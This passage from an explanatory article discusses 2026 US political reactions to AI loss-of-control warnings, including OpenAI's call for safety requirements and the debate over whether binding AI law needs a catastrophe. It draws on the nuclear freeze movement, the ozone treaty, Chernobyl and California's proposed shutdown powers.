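OpenAI also called for mandatory national safety requirements on 9 September, the day after Coxon's warning. Its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, wrote, "The AI policy window is open, for now." Support from companies makes it easier for officials to back regulation, but it may also steer them towards rules the companies will accept. According to the Hindustan Times article, OpenAI and others had welcomed oversight in public but had at times warned privately against measures they considered too burdensome.

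Some of Trump's allies instead suspected a campaign. Cruz and David Sacks, an adviser to the White House, shared posts asking whether Coxon had coordinated with non-profits that warn about AI and give to liberal causes. Coxon said the decision to leave was his own. Despite his suspicion, Cruz was still worried about the danger, which he had called "scary stuff" on television the same week.

Because the reaction had so many causes, the order of events is better evidence than the size of the reaction. The election, data centres and jobs can explain why politicians were ready to talk about AI, but not why so many began to talk about human control of it in the second week of September.

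### Does it take a catastrophe?

People who want strict controls on AI disagree about whether governments will impose them before a disaster. Some expect that only an AI equivalent of the 1986 Chernobyl nuclear accident would make people pay attention. Others think smaller incidents, argument and organised pressure can be enough. Writers on AI often call these smaller incidents warning shots.

Lieu argues for acting early because "emergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure." A government that waits for a disaster has to decide who may shut down what while the damage is spreading. The campaign group Irreplaceable also thinks public pressure can work before a disaster. In December it launched a campaign, modelled on the 1980s movement for a nuclear weapons freeze, to halt development of the most advanced AI.

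The nuclear freeze movement is a mixed precedent. It drew huge crowds, and the House passed a freeze resolution in 1983 although no nuclear war had occurred. But the resolution was not binding, the Reagan administration opposed it, and everyone involved knew what had happened to Hiroshima. The ozone treaty is a better example of binding action before a disaster, though governments had an affordable substitute for the chemicals they restricted.

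Chernobyl only partly supports those who expect a disaster to bring strict rules. Within five months, governments had agreed treaties on reporting nuclear accidents and helping one another after them, but they did not agree a treaty on the safety of nuclear power stations until 1994. The studies of mass shootings are more discouraging, since they found that even repeated deaths did not lead legislators to tighten gun laws more than usual.

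The record of 2026 supports the view that AI risks can get officials' attention without a catastrophe. Incidents with no known deaths, followed by a warning from a little-known researcher, were enough to bring loss of control to Congress's attention and to produce detailed proposals in Washington and Sacramento. The record does not yet give much support to either side on whether binding law requires a catastrophe. Trump's opposition, the fear of falling behind China and the dispute over state laws all held up legislation after members of Congress had become alarmed. A catastrophe might remove those obstacles, or supporters and opponents of legislation might each use it to argue for what they already wanted, as American legislators have done after shootings.

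California may be the first place to show whether a warning shot is enough to make officials act. Its leading politicians support shutdown powers, and the president cannot veto a state law, although Congress could override it. If the legislature passes a law granting those powers in 2027 without a worse incident, that will show that a warning shot can be enough where the politics are favourable.
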